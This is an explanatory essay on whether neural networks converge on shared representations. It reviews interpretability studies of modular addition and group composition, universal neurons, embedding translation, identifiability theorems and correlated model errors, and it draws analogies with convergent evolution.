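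That network made up for the pizza algorithm's weakness by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right when the researchers left it one circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

The clock and pizza networks were trained on the same data and differed mainly in their attention mechanism, the part that controls how much weight each input gets. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while networks with fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Some networks learned neither. These differences looked like a clear counterexample to universality.

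### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose we want to add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock. Dividing each by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, so the answer must leave 1 when divided by 3. Dividing each by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Since 5 leaves 1 when divided by 4, the answer must too. The only hour that meets both conditions is 1 o'clock.

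This exact method doesn't work on a 59-hour clock, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues think networks approximate it. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on that group's circle, and only the right answer does well on every circle. They prove that the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

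Largely the same team published a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They found that the first layer of a clock network arranges pairs of numbers on a disc, just as a pizza network does. This was true even of a trained clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Networks that receive the two numbers' codes side by side, rather than added together, arrange the pairs on a doughnut-shaped surface. Flattening this surface in the right way produces the disc, so the researchers suggest that networks learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it.

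A description can be abstract enough to fit any two methods that work. For example, every network that adds correctly "combines two numbers into their sum". The remainder description is more informative, because it predicts how many circles a network will use and would not fit a network that had memorised the answers. But it leaves large differences between networks unexplained. The simplest networks use all 29 possible circles on a 59-hour clock, while adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own codes for the numbers, reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

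### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of actions that we can combine and undo. Another is the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. A network takes two shuffles as input and has to output the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that networks combine two shuffles by turning each into a matrix, or grid of numbers, multiplying the matrices, and looking for the shuffle that matches the result. The paper reported the same algorithm in networks of two designs trained on seven groups. Every finite group has a limited number of basic matrix forms, called irreducible representations. But when the researchers trained 50 networks on five-card shuffles from different random starting weights, the networks used different forms, and different numbers of them. The researchers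 saw this as evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks follow common principles, and against "strong" universality, in which they contain the same features and circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up for shuffles and came to a different conclusion. In their account, neurons sort the shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that send card 1 to position 5. A typical neuron responds when the combined shuffle is not in a particular set. With five cards, there are 25 of these sets, one for each pairing of a card and a position, and knowing which ones a shuffle belongs to is enough to identify it. Apart from one very simple case, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices.

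Two teams had examined the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about its algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each team was partly right. In their account, the matrices move a small set of points into one another's places, as turning a tetrahedron can swap its corners. Many different shuffles send a given point to the same place, which is why the neurons also seem to sort shuffles into sets. Their account also explains why networks prefer one of two matrix forms of equal size, because a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the preferred form and at least 100 for the other.

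Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. They guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits them with unifying the two accounts, but Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks.

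A recent proof helps explain why the general method is predictable but the details aren't. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training drives each neuron towards a single matrix form. In groups where the order of the actions doesn't matter, such as addition on a clock, a neuron ends up with whichever form was strongest in its random starting weights. The proof covers two-layer networks with a particularly simple kind of neuron, trained on every possible pair of inputs.

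Whether two networks have learned the same thing therefore depends on how much detail we include in the description. They might use the same general method but different matrix forms, with no neuron in one matching a neuron in the other. Knowing the general method may be enough for a researcher deciding what to look for in a new network, but predicting that network's mistakes may require the details. Levine points out that a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on which algorithm training found.

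### Neurons and features in language models

Nobody fully understands what a language model does, so researchers have to compare models indirectly. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, each trained from different random weights. They ran 100 million words and word fragments through each version and looked for neurons in different versions that consistently responded to the same ones. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had such counterparts, though most of these had a clear interpretation.

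*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through training. More than 80 per cent of them were still universal at later stages, and removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

The models could share many features even though few of their neurons are universal, because a feature need not correspond to a single neuron. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a car feature spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. If two models spread the same feature over their neurons differently, comparing single neurons would miss the match.

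Comparisons of larger structures find more agreement. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four models with different random starting weights. Maps of their internal structure looked very similar, although one part developed differently in two of the models. Studies like these keep the design and training data the same, so they mainly test whether the random start matters.

### Translating without a dictionary

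Models from different developers provide a harder test. Many text models summarise a passage as a list of numbers called an embedding. The obvious way to translate one model's embeddings into another's is to run the same passages through both and learn how the results correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a system that learns to translate without seeing both models' embeddings of the same passage, much as someone could match two maps without place names by comparing the pattern of the towns.

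When vec2vec translated embeddings from a model called Granite into those of another called GTR, the closest match was the right passage 99 per cent of the time. When it translated them into GTE's, a third model, the rate was 95 per cent. An older matching method almost never found the right passage in GTE, and ranked it about 2,700th on average. Yet its translations had an average similarity of 0.85 to the correct embeddings, compared with 0.87 for vec2vec, so a translation can have a high similarity score and still be useless for finding the right passage.

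These results are strong evidence that the models arrange passages in related ways, because without pairs there is little else vec2vec could use to translate between their embeddings. But all three models learned from human writing, and even a perfect translation wouldn't show that they produce their embeddings by the same steps.

### The same picture, drawn differently

Networks can also produce the same output with very different internal features. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture, some produced by an open-ended process of evolution and others by ordinary training. The two kinds of network drew the same pictures using dramatically different internal features.

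The paper hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to split a single concept into separate pieces and tangle those pieces with unrelated ones. Suppose two networks draw the same symmetrical face. One draws half the face and mirrors it, while the other has learned each half separately. If we adjust the first network to make an eye larger, both eyes will grow, but the same adjustment to the second might enlarge one eye and bend the mouth. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that representations that match on everything we observe may still respond differently when we intervene.

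This is a counterexample to the claim that the same behaviour requires the same features. It is weaker evidence against convergence among networks trained in the usual way, since the evolved networks came from a very different process. But it suggests that some of the agreement between ordinary networks may come from their training method.

### When must equal predictions mean equal representations?

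Drawing one picture puts few demands on a network. A model that predicts the probabilities of many different words has less freedom, and identifiability theorems describe when its predictions settle its representation. They apply to networks that predict an output y from an input x as follows:

log p(y | x) = f(x) · g(y) − log Z(x)

Here f(x) is the network's representation of the input, a list of numbers, and g(y) is a list of the same length for each possible output y. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Language models typically make their predictions this way.

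Suppose a network predicts tomorrow's weather, with g equal to (1, 0) for rain, (0, 1) for snow and (0, 0) for sun. The first number in f(x) is then the logarithm of how many times more likely rain is than sun, and the second is the same for snow, so the predictions determine the representation exactly. If another network has different values of g but always makes the same predictions, a fixed linear formula will convert its representation into the first network's, provided its values of g are varied enough.

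The lists have to be varied enough for every part of the representation to affect the predictions. If the only possible outputs were rain and sun, the second number in f(x) would have no effect on the predictions, and two networks could use it for completely different things.

The theorem also requires exactly equal predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations. Suppose both networks give sun a probability of 99.98 per cent, but one gives rain 19 times the probability of snow and the other does the reverse. Their predictions are almost identical, but f(x) depends on the ratios between the probabilities, which are very different. If the two networks' ratios for the unlikely weather vary from day to day in unrelated ways, no linear formula will convert one representation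 into the other. The paper's proof uses a similar idea, with both networks giving the same answers probabilities closer and closer to 1. Natural latents have a similar weakness, since two agents can make nearly equal predictions and still have different latents.

Even when a network's predictions don't determine its representation, training might. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* shows that it does for simplified "deep linear" networks. Two such networks can differ in width, depth and training data, yet every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation. The underlying theorem is in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), which also demonstrates the effect in two networks trained on differently transformed pictures of handwritten digits.

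This result comes from the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few randomly chosen examples at a time. The randomness pushes the weights towards the solutions in which the representations match. A preference for simple functions can't explain the match, because all the best solutions compute the same function, whether or not they have the shared representation. The theorem covers stacks of linear layers, which can compute only what a single linear layer could, so these networks can't learn anything like a dog detector. It has not yet been extended to nonlinear networks, which include all modern language models, and the proof suggests at least six ways the agreement could fail.

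## Can a trend among existing systems support a claim about every possible one?

The proofs about shared features cover only simplified networks, so the evidence that capable systems in general must share them comes mostly from networks researchers have examined. Even if all of those networks shared a property, we would still need to know how independent they are of one another and whether future systems will resemble them.

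### Sixty systems or three?

Suppose researchers examine n independent systems and find the property in all of them. If a fraction p of such systems lack the property, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest exception rate we can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With a sample of 60 systems, about 5 per cent of all systems could be exceptions, compared with about 63 per cent with a sample of three.

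Today's models are far from independent. Most language models share a basic design, learn to predict much the same web pages, and then go through similar further training. Some learn partly from the output of older models. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If every pair among n systems has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent systems. With a correlation of 0.32, 60 systems are worth only three, and no number of extra ones would bring the total much above that.

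*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which ten copies of the same model forecast events together. Their errors were so closely correlated that the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group was right slightly less often than a single copy. Different models would presumably be less alike, and the correlation to assume depends on the property in question.

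A large sample of models can also come mostly from a few families. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Ten of these are versions of a model called Orb, ten of EqV2 and eight of MACE. Another nine come from three language models, each counted three times with different prompts, and one is a random baseline. Of the 34 trained models that read the positions of atoms in space, 30 learned at least partly from one or both of the same two collections of materials data.

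The calculation also assumes that the sample comes from the systems we want to know about, but it leaves out systems that nobody has tried to build. Birds, bats and insects evolved powered flight separately, and all of them flap their wings. In 1800, someone might have concluded that nothing heavier than air could fly under its own power without flapping. Examining another thousand species wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because no animal has a propeller. Biologists face a similar problem when they try to predict other paths that evolution could have taken. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) lists the need to imagine organisms unlike those we know among the main difficulties.

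### Shared mistakes

Models might agree because they learned about the same world or because they learned from the same records of it. Their mistakes can help us tell which. Two surveyors who measure a hill correctly will agree even if they have never met. If both overestimate its height by 40 metres, they may well have used the same faulty map.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for company and architecture. This is evidence against the idea that better models become more alike only because they get closer to the truth. However, shared mistakes don't always come from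 shared data, because some wrong answers are plausible whatever a model was trained on.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two independent forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

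*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a case closer to the faulty map. It tested four families of language models on the world's writing systems, and all four overstated some features and understated others in the same way. The paper attributes this to the web text they have in common.

Shared design can also make networks alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity before training and 0.612 after it. So a high score after training doesn't necessarily mean that the models have learned the same things.

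### Changing what networks learn from

Vision models offer some of the best evidence that shared design isn't the whole explanation. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 22,248 pictures of objects through 162 models and broke down each model's measure of how similar the pictures were into 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for animals, for example, and another for a certain texture. They then checked how often each dimension reappeared in other models.

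People found no clear meaning in 4 per cent of the most widely shared dimensions, compared with 78 per cent of the least shared. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgements of which objects are alike (0.76). Architecture didn't explain the sharing, and untrained networks showed almost none. Mahner and colleagues suggest that brains and networks are both picking up the structure of the visual world.

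But larger and more accurate models did not have more shared dimensions, which counts against the idea that vision models converge as they become more capable. Further training to match human judgements increased the number of shared dimensions in eight of nine models, so these dimensions may partly reflect how people sort objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours models suited to tasks people find useful.

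Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, varied one factor at a time across eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, to find out what makes a network resemble the brain. They measured how well a linear formula could predict people's brain activity from a network's representation of the picture those people were looking at. Training raised the largest model's average score from 0.03 to 0.09. Size mattered less, as scores ranged only from 0.096 to 0.107 among four trained models with between 21 million and 1.1 billion weights.

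The researchers also trained three identical networks, each on 10 million images of a different kind: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain during training, but the network trained on photographs ended up the closest, even in the area that handles the earliest stage of vision. The other two still matched early visual areas to some extent, so networks may learn some of the same simple features from very different images. The comparison slightly favored the network trained on photographs, because the people in the scanners were looking at everyday scenes, which the other two had not been trained on.

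The evidence from models of molecules and materials is similarly mixed. Models that better predicted a material's energy had representations closer to those of the best model. Models that read a molecule as a string of text also had representations somewhat similar to those of models that read the positions of its atoms. But for familiar kinds of material, the training data mattered more than the design. Two different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than one design trained on two datasets.

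On large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models did badly, yet they became more alike in some respects because their representations left out the same information. Similarity between models can therefore be a sign that they all miss the same things. Another model, MACE-OFF, did well on small molecules without resembling the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think MACE-OFF generalises poorly, which is reasonable because it scores lower than Orb on a broader test.

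AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its internal activity. This is a counterexample to the view that networks share our concepts only because they learn from human data. However, AlphaZero had the same board, rules and aim as human players, and few other tasks match ours so closely.

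The overlap wasn't complete either. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) finds that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers extracted new concepts from the program, made puzzles from them, and had four top grandmasters study the puzzles to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts. This fits better with the idea that capable minds can learn one another's concepts than with the idea that they will all start with the same ones.

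### Replaying the history of life

Biologists have long argued about a similar question. In 1989, Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like human beings would evolve a second time, because a small change early on could alter everything that followed. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, instead thinks evolution is remarkably predictable, because surprisingly few options are available and separate lineages keep arriving at the same solutions.

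Eyes, a standard example, show how hard it is to count independent cases. According to *The new biology*, a 1977 publication concluded that light-sensing cells had evolved separately 40 to 65 times. In the 1990s, researchers found that flies, mice and humans use versions of the same gene, Pax-6, to build their eyes. Very different animals also share genes for light-sensitive pigments.

*Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression* (Picciani, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compares the eye-bearing tissues of three species of jellyfish, a group in which eyes have evolved at least nine times. These tissues mostly used different genes, but all three species drew on light-sensing genes inherited from a distant ancestor. We could therefore count nine origins of the eye as an organ but only one origin of its light-sensing chemistry.

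The nearest thing to Gould's experiment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that all 12 evolved faster growth and larger cells. Many of the same genes changed across the populations, though rarely through the same mutation.

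Each flask also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. For about 31,000 generations, none of the 12 populations could use it. Then one evolved the ability and grew several times larger, but none of the others had evolved it after 65,000 generations. When the researchers restarted the successful population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in samples from generation 20,000 or later, so it depended on earlier chance mutations.

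Conway Morris accepts that this was an accident of history but calls it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can use citrate and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability from loops of DNA called plasmids. That is a fair point about bacteria in general, but it is less helpful for predicting what one population will do, and people who worry about AI often need to make predictions about a single system.

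We can't work out how common convergence is from lists of similar species, because we rarely know how many lineages faced the same conditions and evolved something else. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other predators could have benefited from them and never evolved them. Elephants, chameleons and octopuses each evolved only once. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its wildlife came to include flightless birds unlike the animals anywhere else, such as kiwis, giant moas and flightless parrots.

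According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, the question is now when evolution repeats itself, not whether it can. The clearest pattern Blount and colleagues found is that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones, perhaps because they share genes and ways of developing. If the same is true of AI, networks with similar designs and data should agree most, and most of the networks researchers have compared are similar in these ways.

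### The world, or the world as people record it?

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation along these lines in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that networks also have an Umwelt, which depends on their design, data and training goal. Vision models mostly learn from photographs people took of places where people live, and often learn to sort them into categories people named. These models may therefore form one cluster of similar systems among many possible ones.

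This view allows for some very widely shared representations. Sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so animals with very different senses might represent obstacles in similar ways. But Bosch and colleagues expect systems to share representations only where their needs and circumstances overlap.

A defender of universal convergence can reply that today's data is too narrow. A network that learned from photographs, sonar, satellite images and protein structures would have more reason to represent whatever lies behind them all. Mahner and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since a model trained only on faces had fewer shared dimensions than similar models trained on varied objects. Bosch and colleagues answer that even a network that combined every Umwelt would need a way to select what matters for its task, so only parts of it would resemble any particular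 creature.

Critics could also answer that the combined data would still contain only what people chose to measure, with instruments people designed. That is true, but it could make the shared-data explanation impossible to refute. Radio telescopes record things that nobody can see, and critics who consider even that data too human need to say what data they would accept.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the data and the networks' ability independently. Some networks could learn about a forest from photographs and others from sonar, with several levels of ability in each group. If the forest itself drives convergence, then as the networks improve, the two groups should increasingly agree about things that both kinds of data reveal, such as where the trees are. Any remaining differences should mostly be errors that shrink with further improvement. If the data drives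 convergence, the groups should stay in separate clusters even as both improve, and their differences should be predictable from the data and the task.

A simulated world would allow a stricter test, because researchers would know what was in it. They could give two groups of networks different misleading records of that world, such as one set of photographs that makes rare animals look common and another that makes common animals look rare. If capable networks in both groups worked out the true numbers from other clues in their records, that would be good evidence that they were converging on an accurate picture of the world. If each group kept reproducing the distortions in its own records, however capable its networks became, shared data would be the better explanation.
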